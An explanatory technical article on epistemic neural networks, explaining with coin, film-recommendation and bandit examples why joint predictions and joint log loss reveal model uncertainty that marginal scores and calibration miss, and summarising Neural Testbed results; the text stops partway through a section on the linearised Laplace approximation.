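# Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions as a test of what large models do not know

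## What a single probability leaves out

An epistemic neural network (ENN) is a neural network that takes a random extra input alongside the data. The more its output for a given case varies with that extra input, the more there is still to learn about the case. Osband, Wen and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the idea in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). They proposed judging such networks by their joint predictions, the probabilities a model gives to several outcomes taken together. Researchers have mostly judged models on one outcome at a time, but two models that score the same on that test can score very differently on joint predictions.

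### Marginal predictions, log loss and calibration

An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for a photograph. A language model does the same for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The probabilities for the label of one input, taken alone, are called a marginal prediction.

The usual score for a marginal prediction is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 nats when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 nats when it is 0.5, 4.61 nats when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is zero.

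Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier assigns 80 percent probability to each of many answers, about 80 percent of them are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

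A joint prediction of order τ gives a probability to every possible combination of τ labels. With ten classes and τ = 5, there are 100,000 combinations. The five inputs may be different images or the same image repeated, as if five people were to label it in turn. A marginal prediction is the case τ = 1. Joint predictions are scored with the same log loss, −ln P(y₁, …, y_τ), where P is the probability the model gave to the combination that occurred.

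### Two coins with the same odds

Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be removed with more data, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity. A marginal prediction combines both in one number. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of coins to show what information this loses.

Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair. The other coin (call it the fixed coin) lands the same way every time, but the forecaster has never flipped it and thinks "always heads" and "always tails" equally likely. For the next flip of either coin the only sensible forecast is 50 percent heads. For the next two flips, the forecasts part ways:

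| Two flips | Fair coin | Fixed coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A forecaster who treats ten flips of the fixed coin as independent multiplies ten marginal predictions of one half, so every sequence gets a probability of 1/1,024 and the joint log loss is 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats. The right joint prediction puts one half on ten heads and one half on ten tails. One of the two must occur, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The losses differ by a factor of ten even though the marginal predictions are the same.

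Predicting that outcomes go together lowers the loss only when they do. For the fair coin, the fixed-coin prediction gives probability zero to any sequence that contains both heads and tails. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 1,022 are mixed, so the loss is almost certain to be infinite. A forecaster who does not know which of the two coins is being tossed can give each possibility half the weight. The loss is then 1.38 nats if the coin turns out to be fixed and 7.62 nats if the fair coin gives a mixed sequence. In each case, that is about 0.69 nats more than the loss from the right prediction for that coin.

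Conditioning on the first flip shows where the difference comes from. If the first flip in the table is heads, the probability of a second head is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the fixed coin. The joint log loss of a sequence is the sum of the losses on each flip given the flips before it, so a good forecaster of the fixed coin incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on the first flip and none afterwards, while one who assumes independence incurs 0.69 nats on each of the ten flips. A joint prediction therefore determines how the forecaster would revise the next prediction after seeing some of the answers.

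The example also works with uneven odds. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters who both give the next coin flip a one-third chance of tails. The first is sure that the coin lands tails one time in three. The second thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a probability of one third for tails and two thirds for heads. The first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

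Repeated flips of one fixed coin come up heads always or never, so the 50 percent forecast is calibrated only across a large collection of fixed coins, half of which land heads. A neural network's calibration is normally of this kind, because researchers compute it over many different inputs, and the network may give the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 50 percent forecast that averages over coins with opposite biases. It proves that if a model's predictions for *pairs* of answers to the same question are calibrated, those predictions also give the correct spread of the true probabilities around the marginal one. In the table, the fixed coin has a probability of 0.5 for two heads, where independence would imply 0.25. The difference of 0.25 equals the variance of that coin's true chance of heads,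 which is either 0 or 1. For the fair coin the difference is zero.

The terminology is less settled than the arithmetic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for far more than two concepts. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), discusses a belief split between two possibilities, each of which makes the outcome certain, much like the belief about the fixed coin. This belief has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to none if it means how many possibilities remain, since only two are left. The joint prediction is the same under either definition, which is a practical reason to measure it instead.

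Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a more troublesome point about the phrase "more data would remove". The paper's counterexample amounts to the two coins above, with a training set that contains only flips of the fair coin. The uncertainty about the fixed coin is epistemic, because one flip of that coin would remove it, but even a million flips of the fair coin would not reduce it. The definition therefore has to specify where the extra data come from.

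### From coins to networks

Osband and colleagues' example for networks is a drawing that could be labelled a rabbit or a duck. A classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. People may split evenly over the drawing, as with the fair coin, or they may all agree on one label that the classifier has seen too few examples to learn, as with the fixed coin. A conventional network gives the same output in both cases. Its only joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions, which treats all labels as independent.

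To do better, a model has to represent more than one hypothesis about the world. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) does this with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, instead of a single value for each. Calculating that distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, switches off random parts of the network at each prediction and uses the variation in the results to estimate uncertainty.

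An ensemble, a cruder and more popular device, consists of several copies of a network trained separately from different random starting points. Each copy, or particle, represents one plausible answer. For the fixed coin, an ideal ensemble would have one particle that gives heads a probability of 1 and another that gives tails a probability of 1. If each particle first predicts all ten flips and the ensemble then averages the results, ten heads gets the correct probability of one half. If the ensemble instead averages the particles' probabilities for each flip and then multiplies, ten heads gets 1/1,024. Using only the averaged marginal predictions therefore discards the disagreement between particles, which is the part that bears on epistemic uncertainty.

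Real particles are not guaranteed to disagree where they should. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that disagreement between particles does not reveal an error they all share. Ensembles also need resources in proportion to the number of particles, which makes a full ensemble impractical for the largest models, as Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. Osband and colleagues put the usual limit at ten particles or fewer, and designed the epinet, a small add-on network, to get around it.

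### Choosing which coin to flip

The difference between the coins matters when a prediction guides a choice. Suppose a player has ten flips, may choose either coin for each flip, and earns a point for every head. Flipping the fair coin ten times earns five points on average. But the player can also start with the fixed coin, stay with it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This plan earns ten points half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, for an overall average of 7.25. The player could not tell from the marginal predictions alone that this plan is better, because both coins are given a 50 percent chance of heads.

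This is a small bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the chosen option's result. Playing well requires some exploration, meaning choices made partly to gain information. Thompson sampling is a simple method of exploration from 1933. The player draws one plausible model of the world at random, according to current beliefs, and takes the action that is best in that model. In the two-coin example, half the time the player draws "always heads", flips the fixed coin, and learns which side it always lands on. Otherwise the player draws "always tails", flips the fair coin, and draws again next round.

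A player who treats all flips as independent gets no such benefit. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, describe such an agent with a bag of coins of unknown bias. Its marginal predictions before the first toss are as good as anyone's, but it never improves its choices because it assumes that no toss gives information about any other. Wen and colleagues prove more general results about such decisions.

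### Large models that are already calibrated

Developers train large pretrained models once on huge collections of text or images, then adapt them to many tasks. Some researchers think these models make special methods for uncertainty unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) quote sceptics who ask, with so much data available, "what do we need Bayes for?"

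Sceptics can point to evidence that single models are already well calibrated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found ensembles the best calibrated method on image data that differed strongly from the training data, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that recent single models for images were well calibrated under such shifts without any special treatment. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues showed that one larger network could match the uncertainty estimates and robustness of an ensemble of smaller ones. The evidence from language models is at least as strong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated even about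 the meaning of their answers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found almost nothing to correct in the calibration of 45 public language-model checkpoints, as their attempts to improve it reduced the log loss by less than 0.34 percent.

Some of these results are less consistent than they sound. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that calibration breaks after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and when the model reasons step by step before it answers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image models were systematically underconfident on familiar data, and that the calibration patterns seen on web images did not carry over to medical images.

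Even a perfectly calibrated model can be close to useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. They show that the expected log loss of any calibrated model is the sum of the unpredictability that remains given the full context and the information in the context that the model fails to use. The model's average stated uncertainty equals that sum, so it can't be used to tell how much comes from each term.

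The argument against ensembles has the same gap. Abe and colleagues compared models on accuracy, log loss, the Brier score (a squared-error measure for probabilities) and calibration error, all computed one label at a time. The good and bad forecasts for the fixed coin get identical scores on all these measures. A larger network may well match an ensemble's marginal predictions, but that does not show how either would do on joint predictions.

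Larger models reduce the problem only slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement within language-model ensembles falls with model size N roughly as N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so making a model ten times larger reduces disagreement by only 17 to 37 percent. The sceptics have a stronger case against ensembles as the remedy. Ensembles require a lot of compute, and in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) identified a way they fail when large language models are fine-tuned, which is the setting where most people now meet these networks.

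## Why good decisions can require joint predictions

Joint predictions are worth the extra effort only if they would change someone's decision. Wen and colleagues worked out when that happens for one-off choices, for learners that receive their data as a stream, and for bandits. Osband and colleagues added a theorem and used these results to justify scoring epistemic neural networks on joint log loss. Small examples are enough to show that marginal predictions can fail, but guaranteeing that good joint predictions lead to good decisions takes predictions that are far more accurate, and sometimes far longer, than the usual tests require.

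### Two films for an unknown customer

A service recommends two films out of four to a new customer, and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one of them. Customers come in two equally common types, and the service does not know which type this one is. In Wen and colleagues' example, the probabilities of enjoying each film are these, to two decimals:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
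| Customer of type A | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Customer of type B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the service uses only the marginal predictions in the bottom row, it picks films 3 and 4. Every customer, whatever their type, then has a 13 percent chance of enjoying neither. Films 1 and 2 each have a lower marginal probability of being enjoyed, but every customer is almost certain to enjoy one of the two.

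Multiplying the marginal predictions leads the service to choose the wrong pair. It puts the chance of success at 75 percent for films 1 and 2 and about 85 percent for films 3 and 4, but the real figures are almost 100 percent and 87 percent. If the service knew the customer's type, learning that they enjoyed one film would not change its prediction for another. The outcomes are linked only because the service does not know the type. If the customer enjoyed film 1, they must be type A and will not enjoy film 2. A joint prediction of order τ = 2 includes this link, so the service can use it to choose the right pair.

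### Perfect marginals and random choices

Osband and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes the failure as complete as it can be. There are τ labels, each either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all τ labels are the same, like repeated flips of the fixed coin. The decision-maker has to choose a list of τ signs, a₁ to a_τ, from the 2^τ possible lists, and receives the reward

1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ)/τ)²

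Each product a_t y_t is +1 if the chosen sign matches the label and −1 if it does not. The reward is therefore 1 when exactly half the signs match and 0 when all or none match. If τ is even, anyone who knows that the labels are all the same can guarantee a reward of 1 by choosing equal numbers of pluses and minuses.

Suppose a predictor's marginal predictions are exactly right, at 50 percent for every label, and it multiplies them to get a joint prediction. Squaring the sum in the reward gives τ terms of the form (a_t y_t)², each equal to 1, and cross terms that average to zero if the labels are independent, as this joint prediction assumes. The expected square is then τ, and dividing by τ² leaves 1/τ. The predicted average reward is therefore 1 − 1/τ for every list, so the decision-maker has no reason to prefer one list to another and picks at random. The true average reward of a randomly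 chosen list is also 1 − 1/τ, because its random signs make the cross terms average to zero.

In the informal version of the theorem, the predictor has a small marginal log loss. In the proof, this loss is 0.69 nats per label, which is small only in the sense that no predictor could do better when predicting these labels one at a time.

The theorem establishes only that bad cases exist. How much the decision-maker loses in any real case depends on the reward. Under the reward used in the proof, two of the four lists earn 1 at τ = 2 and the other two earn nothing, so choosing at random loses 0.5 on average. At τ = 10 a random list already earns 0.9 on average, and the loss is only 0.1. The loss is this small because of the reward, not the number of labels. Suppose the reward were instead 1 for matching exactly half the labels and 0 for anything else. The predictor would again rate all lists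 equally, but at τ = 10 only 252 of the 1,024 lists match exactly half, so a random choice would earn 0.25 on average, while an informed one would earn 1.

### How a small joint error limits the loss

The guarantee in the other direction covers every reward between 0 and 1 that depends on an action and τ labels. Wen and colleagues proved it, and it is Theorem 2 in Osband and colleagues' paper. Let P be the joint prediction that perfect reasoning from the training data would give, and P̂ the model's joint prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

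d_KL = Σ P(y₁, …, y_τ) ln [P(y₁, …, y_τ) / P̂(y₁, …, y_τ)],

is the model's expected joint log loss minus the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve with the same training data. If the decision-maker takes the action that looks best under P̂, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 d_KL).

The proof needs one further quantity, the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing P with P̂ changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. Consider the action that is truly best:

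1. Its expected reward under P̂ is at most δ lower than its true expected reward.
2. The chosen action does at least as well under P̂, since that is why the decision-maker chose it.
3. The true expected reward of the chosen action is at most δ lower than its expected reward under P̂.

The total shortfall is at most 2δ. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(d_KL/2), so the shortfall is at most √(2 d_KL). Jensen's inequality (the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average) then extends this bound from one set of inputs to the average over many. Wen and colleagues' printed proof omits step 3 but uses a bound twice as loose as necessary in step 1, so it arrives at the same constant.

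When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no decision can lose more than 1, so the bound √(2 d_KL) guarantees nothing once d_KL reaches 0.5 nats. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a d_KL of at most 0.005 nats for all τ labels jointly, rather than for each label. In the example behind Theorem 1, the product of perfect marginals has a divergence of (τ − 1) ln 2, which is 0.69 nats at τ = 2 and 6.24 nats at τ = 10, so the bound offers no protection there.

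Outside simulations, evaluators cannot check whether a model meets the condition, because d_KL depends partly on the loss of the perfect predictor, which they do not know. They can estimate the model's joint log loss from test data. Since the perfect predictor's loss is the same for every model, a lower joint log loss means a lower d_KL and a tighter guarantee. However, d_KL may still be far above 0.005 nats, and the model may not make the better choice in a particular problem, because the guarantee only limits the worst case.

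### Learning without keeping the data

Joint predictions can matter even for a learner that makes only marginal ones. Wen and colleagues consider a learner that receives examples one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it. Its score is the KL divergence between the best possible prediction for the next label and its own, summed over all steps. The learner's parameters after t examples, θ_t, are its only record of past examples, and it computes the next parameters using only θ_t and the newest example. A network trained in a single pass through its data works this way.

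Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a learner whose excess loss from step t to the end adds up to at most ε nats. The parameters θ_t must then contain all the information that the past data hold about the entire sequence of future labels, except for at most ε nats:

I(future labels; θ_t) ≥ I(future labels; past data) − ε

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces the log loss in predicting another. Both sides are conditioned on the future inputs.

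The proof splits the joint log loss into one loss per label, as with the coin flips. An ideal forecaster that starts with θ_t and sees the new examples as they arrive could run the learner's own updates, so its forecasts are on average at least as good as the learner's. Its total excess loss is therefore at most ε. This total equals the KL divergence between the best joint prediction from all the past data and the best joint prediction from θ_t, and that divergence is exactly the information that θ_t lacks.

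A fixed coin always lands on the same side, but the learner doesn't know which. A second coin has landed heads in half of a thousand flips. The forecast for both is 50 percent heads. After one flip of each, the forecast for the fixed coin should change to 0 or 100 percent, while the forecast for the second should hardly change. A learner that had kept only the 50 percent forecasts could not update both correctly, and its marginal predictions would be worse from the next flip on.

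The theorem is about what the parameters contain, which is a weaker condition than requiring the model to output joint predictions. A network's weights might contain the necessary information even if there is no way to extract a joint prediction from them. The condition also holds trivially when a developer stores all the data and retrains from scratch, because the stored data then count as part of θ_t.

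Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, tried to use a network's joint predictions in place of retraining. They trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on images of handwritten digits. To update it on five more labelled images, they took 10,000 dropout variants of the network and gave more weight to those that predicted the five labels well. With exact joint predictions, this would be as good as learning from the images. When the five images came from a sequence chosen to be informative, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, whereas retraining on the same images raised it by 2.0 points. With randomly chosen images, reweighting made no difference to accuracy, and retraining raised it by 1.8 points. This was a first experiment with one method, but it shows that a model's joint predictions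 can be too poor to learn from.

### One arm worth trying

In a bandit problem, the player's choices also determine which data the player sees. Wen and colleagues extend the choice between two coins to K options, or arms. The player knows that K − 1 ordinary arms pay out like the fair coin and that the last, uncertain arm pays out like the fixed one. The best plan is still to try the uncertain arm first. In a long game, this plan earns an average of about 0.75 points a round, compared with 0.5 from playing only the ordinary arms.

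All K arms have the same marginal prediction, so a player who has only those predictions must choose at random, and needs K rounds on average to reach the informative arm. With ten arms, the player loses only a little over two points in total, because one try of that arm settles the question and the marginal predictions are enough from then on. The loss would be far worse if the ordinary arms gave a reward 51 percent of the time. A player who always took the arm with the best marginal prediction would then never try the informative one, and would lose about 0.245 points every round. Wen and colleagues mention a similar case, in which one action gives no reward itself but reveals how everything else works.

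Jointly predicting two plays of the same arm is enough to distinguish the last arm from the others. With many arms whose payoffs are unknown and possibly related, it is much less obvious how many outcomes a model has to predict together.

### What the regret bound requires

Regret is the expected total reward that a player loses over T rounds compared with always playing the best arm. To bound it, Wen and colleagues designed an approximate form of Thompson sampling for K arms that each pay 0 or 1 with some unknown probability. In each round,

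1. the model generates a table of τ imagined rounds, with an outcome for every arm in each;
2. the player treats this table as if it were real data and draws a set of payoff probabilities that are plausible in its light;
3. the player takes the arm with the highest probability in that draw, sees the real outcome, and updates the model.

The method works with any model that can generate such tables, whether an ensemble, a Bayesian neural network or something else. Suppose that in every round the KL divergence between the exact joint prediction for the table and the model's is at most ε on average. Theorem 5.1 then gives

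Regret ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + T × K/√(2τ) + T × √(2ε)

√(½ K T ln K) is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling and covers the ordinary regret from exploring. Its proof ties the regret in each round to the information that the round yields about which arm to aim for. That information totals at most ln K nats, because there are only K arms to choose from. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 339 points, or 0.034 per round, and the per-round bound shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

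The other two costs do not shrink. The quantity K/√(2τ) arises because a table of τ imagined rounds pins down the payoff probabilities only roughly, and the proof adds up an error of at most 1/√(2τ) for each arm. For ten arms it has these values:

| Order τ | 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss per round, K/√(2τ) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

No round can lose more than 1 point, so with ten arms the bound gives no information up to τ = 50. Reducing this part of it to 0.1 takes τ = 5,000, whereas tests of joint predictions typically use τ = 10. The required τ grows with the square of K, the number of arms, so the same 0.1 takes τ = 200 for two arms and τ = 500,000 for a hundred. Wen and colleagues describe predictions over a number of steps proportional to K as sufficient, but their condition is τ ≥ K/ε, and ε must shrink as K grows to keep the loss small. For ten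 arms and a loss of 0.1 from this source, ε is 0.002, so K/ε is again 5,000.

The loss of √(2ε) comes from errors in the model's joint prediction, by much the same reasoning as for a single decision. Keeping it to at most 0.1 a round again requires a divergence of at most 0.005 nats, but now for the whole table, which has 50,000 outcomes when K = 10 and τ = 5,000. Lengthening the table can't reduce the divergence, so raising τ to reduce the other loss may increase this one. Wen and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, as τ grows without limit, the divergence approaches the divergence between the exact beliefs about the environment and the model's. This limit is often infinite for an ensemble, because a finite set of particles rules out every possibility between them.

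The proof requires all these figures, but a player may do very well with τ = 10. In the informative-arm problem, for example, τ = 2 is enough. The bound does not justify expecting this in general, so the case for low-order predictions has to rest on experiments.

### Whether the lasting loss is real

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that regret can grow in proportion to T even when the approximate beliefs stay within a fixed distance of the exact ones, however small that distance is. A loss that continues at a constant rate is therefore not always the result of a loose proof. The type of mistake depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. If the bound is on the divergence from the exact beliefs to the approximate ones, the approximation may keep a little too much probability on a bad arm, and the player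 goes on choosing that arm at a constant rate. If the bound is on the reverse divergence, the approximation may drop the best arm altogether when the exact beliefs give it little weight. Adding a small, slowly declining amount of random exploration fixes the neglect of a good arm but not the persistent choice of a bad one.

Joint log loss corresponds to the divergence from the exact prediction to the model's, so it controls the divergence in only that direction. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) confirms that regret can grow in proportion to T in the worst case even when the divergence in one direction is small, and proves that slower growth is achievable when the divergence is controlled in both directions. The worst case is built by choosing the most harmful error that the bound allows, so it does not show that an ordinary network with a small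 error would fail in this way.

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*. The theorem of Wen and colleagues covers only outcomes of 0 or 1, and its condition on ε concerns predictions made after the player's own history of choices. A low loss on held-out data therefore does not guarantee that the condition holds. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues use a sequence model to fill in every outcome that the player has not seen, for all T rounds. The model generates these outcomes one at a time, predicting each from the ones before it, including those it has already generated. The player then takes the arm with the best average across the observed and generated outcomes. Wen and colleagues had suggested a similar shortcut, using the averages of the imagined outcomes, and conjectured that a comparable bound would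 hold.

The resulting bound on regret per round is

√(K ln K/(2T)) + √((K/2) × excess loss)

where the excess loss is how far the model's log loss on a full sequence of T outcomes for one arm exceeds the lowest achievable. By the chain rule this is a joint log loss of order T, although the developer trains the model only to predict the next outcome. The cost of exploring is the same as before, and K/√(2τ) has gone, because the model generates the whole game instead of a sample of τ rounds. The accuracy required is no gentler. With ten arms, keeping the remaining cost to 0.1 a round takes an excess loss of 0.002 nats over the whole sequence. The proof also assumes that new problems resemble the training problems, that the arms are independent of one another, and that the order of an arm's outcomes carries no information.

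In this bound too, the regret from prediction error persists however long the game lasts, and Cai and colleagues give an example where a slightly wrong starting belief leaves the regret per round constant. This happens because a player who wrongly rules out an arm stops trying it and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake, whereas a passive learner keeps receiving such evidence. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to problems where each round brings new information, such as the features of the next user, and reuses some of Wen and colleagues' proof techniques.

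### When marginal predictions are enough

Marginal predictions are enough for a decision if its reward depends on one label and nobody learns from the outcome. The guarantee for a single decision then applies with τ = 1, and its d_KL is the excess marginal log loss. An example is a filter that blocks or delivers each email, as long as its model stays fixed.

Kirsch and colleagues argue that marginal log loss is the right measure for a model that stays fixed after deployment, and joint log loss for one that keeps adapting to new data. This is a useful correction to the idea that joint scores are always better, but it does not fit the film example. The film service makes one choice with a fixed model and learns nothing from it, yet it still needs a joint prediction because its success depends on the combination of two labels.

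Marginal predictions are enough when the goal is to maximise an expected total, however many outcomes it includes. If the service wanted the customer to enjoy as many films as possible, it should choose films 3 and 4, with 1.23 enjoyed on average against 1 for films 1 and 2. Marginal predictions give the correct answer here because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes are linked. They are also enough for a classifier that sorts a million photographs if each label is judged separately. That classifier needs joint predictions when a mistake on one photograph changes how much a mistake on another matters, or when somebody has to decide which photographs to have labelled next.

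## How joint predictions are scored, and what the score shows

If a model doesn't directly output the joint probability of the observed labels, an evaluator has to estimate it to compute the model's joint log loss. The evaluator also has to choose batches of inputs whose labels give information about one another. Choosing the inputs has proved harder than estimating the probability, and the choice largely determines what a good score means.

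### Estimating the loss from sampled models

A table of joint probabilities for ten labels with ten classes each would have ten billion entries. The loss needs only one of them, the probability of the combination that occurred. Osband and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Draw one plausible model, such as a particle from an ensemble or a network with one random pattern of dropout.
2. Multiply the probabilities that this model gives to the observed labels, one for each input in the batch.
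3. Repeat this for M drawn models and average the M products.
4. Take minus the natural logarithm of the average.

In symbols, with p_m for the m-th drawn model, the estimate is

−ln [ (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y₁ | x₁) × … × p_m(y_τ | x_τ) ]

A plain network offers only one model to draw, so its joint loss is simply the sum of its marginal losses.

The number of models needed can grow very quickly with the number of different inputs. Suppose a batch has one flip from each of ten coins, each coin always lands on the same side, and each drawn model assigns that side at random. A model reproduces all ten results with probability 1/1,024. With M = 1,000, there is a 38 percent chance that no model does, which makes the estimated loss infinite, although the correct value is 6.93 nats. If the ten flips came from only two coins, one model in four would reproduce them. Real networks seldom give probabilities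 of exactly 0 or 1, so their estimated loss is less likely to be infinite, but with too few samples it is still too high on average because −ln is a convex function.

### The Neural Testbed

Real datasets do not include the true probabilities of their labels, so Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed from artificial problems. In each problem, a randomly initialised network defines the true probabilities. This network has two hidden layers of 50 units, takes a point in the plane as input, and outputs the probabilities of two classes. The testbed draws input points from a normal distribution and draws their labels from the network's probabilities. A temperature setting controls how noisy the labels are.

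The problems cover three temperatures and seven training set sizes, from 1 to 1,000 examples, with ten random problems for each combination. Every method trains on the same kind of data and then predicts 1,000 test batches per problem, using M = 1,000 sampled models for each prediction. In this version, the inputs in a batch are independent random points.

The evaluator knows the generating network, so the testbed reports the log loss minus the log loss of the true probabilities. Even perfect reasoning from the training data would not bring this difference to zero, because a finite training set leaves some doubt about which network generated the data.

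The comparison covers a plain network, an ensemble, dropout and four less familiar methods. Bayes by backprop gives each weight a bell-shaped distribution and trains its centre and width. A hypermodel turns a random index into the weights of a network. The third is an ensemble in which each particle has a prior network, a fixed, randomly initialised network whose output is added to the particle's own. Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) adds noise during training so that the weights wander among plausible values, and saves many of the networks along the way. With unlimited computing time it should approach exact Bayesian reasoning. The results were:

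| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Marginal loss | Joint loss, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
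| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The plain network has the lowest calibration error but one of the worst joint losses. The ensemble with prior networks has the lowest accuracy and the highest calibration error of the seven, yet only MCMC has a lower joint loss. An ordinary ensemble has a joint loss hardly better than a single network's. Osband and colleagues tried up to 100 particles and found no clear gain beyond ten.

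The figures contain some sampling error. A plain network's joint loss at τ = 10 should be ten times its marginal loss, or 1.29, but the table has 1.367, presumably because the testbed estimates each order from its own random batches. Differences of a few hundredths in the last column therefore mean little, but the gap of about 0.25 nats between the hypermodel and the ordinary methods is much larger.

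Two features of the design favour the methods that scored best. The researchers tuned every method to minimise the marginal loss plus a tenth of the joint loss, so the results compare methods adjusted for joint prediction, and other tuning might have given better calibration. More importantly, they drew the ensemble's prior networks from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data. This gave the ensemble a correct prior over the problems it was tested on, which nobody has for photographs or text.

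To test whether the results depended on the generator, the researchers kept the tuned settings and changed the generating network, trying seven activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) and widths from 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint losses stayed highly correlated from one generator to another, but their marginal losses were less correlated, and the correlation was negative for the least similar generators. This is good evidence that the methods' ranking by joint loss does not depend on one exact generator, although all the alternatives were still small random networks.

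### What the losses guarantee

The guarantee of √(2 d_KL) for a single decision needs the excess over the loss of perfect reasoning, which is unknown even here. The MCMC result can stand in for it. Subtracting 0.947 from the plain network's 1.367 leaves 0.420 nats, and √(2 × 0.420) is 0.92. With rewards between 0 and 1, a decision that depends on ten labels could then lose up to 0.92 in expected reward. The same calculation for the other methods, and for decisions that depend on one label, gives:

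| Method | Largest possible loss, one label | Largest possible loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Hypermodel | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.12 | 0.37 |

For decisions about one label there is nothing to choose between the methods. For ten labels, four of them come with almost no guarantee.

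These limits are probably too low. Perfect reasoning has the lowest average loss that any method can reach, so its true loss is at most 0.947, and the real excesses are at least as large as those used here. If its loss were only 0.08 nats below 0.947, the limit for the plain network would rise to 1, which guarantees nothing, and the limit for the ensemble with prior networks would rise to 0.54. Even the 0.068 nats by which that ensemble exceeds MCMC is more than ten times the 0.005 needed to keep the possible loss below 0.1.

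All these limits are for the worst case. Joint loss correlates with performance in the bandit problems that Osband and colleagues built from the same generator, which is more direct evidence that it matters in practice.

### A Bayesian method that scored worse than a plain network

In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) tested another method on the testbed, the linearised Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and puts a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its weights. The distribution is narrower in directions where a small change in the weights would raise the training loss more quickly. The linearised version replaces the network with its straight-line approximation near the trained weights. The outputs for any set of inputs, before they are converted to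 probabilities, then have a joint normal distribution, so the method should be well suited to joint prediction.

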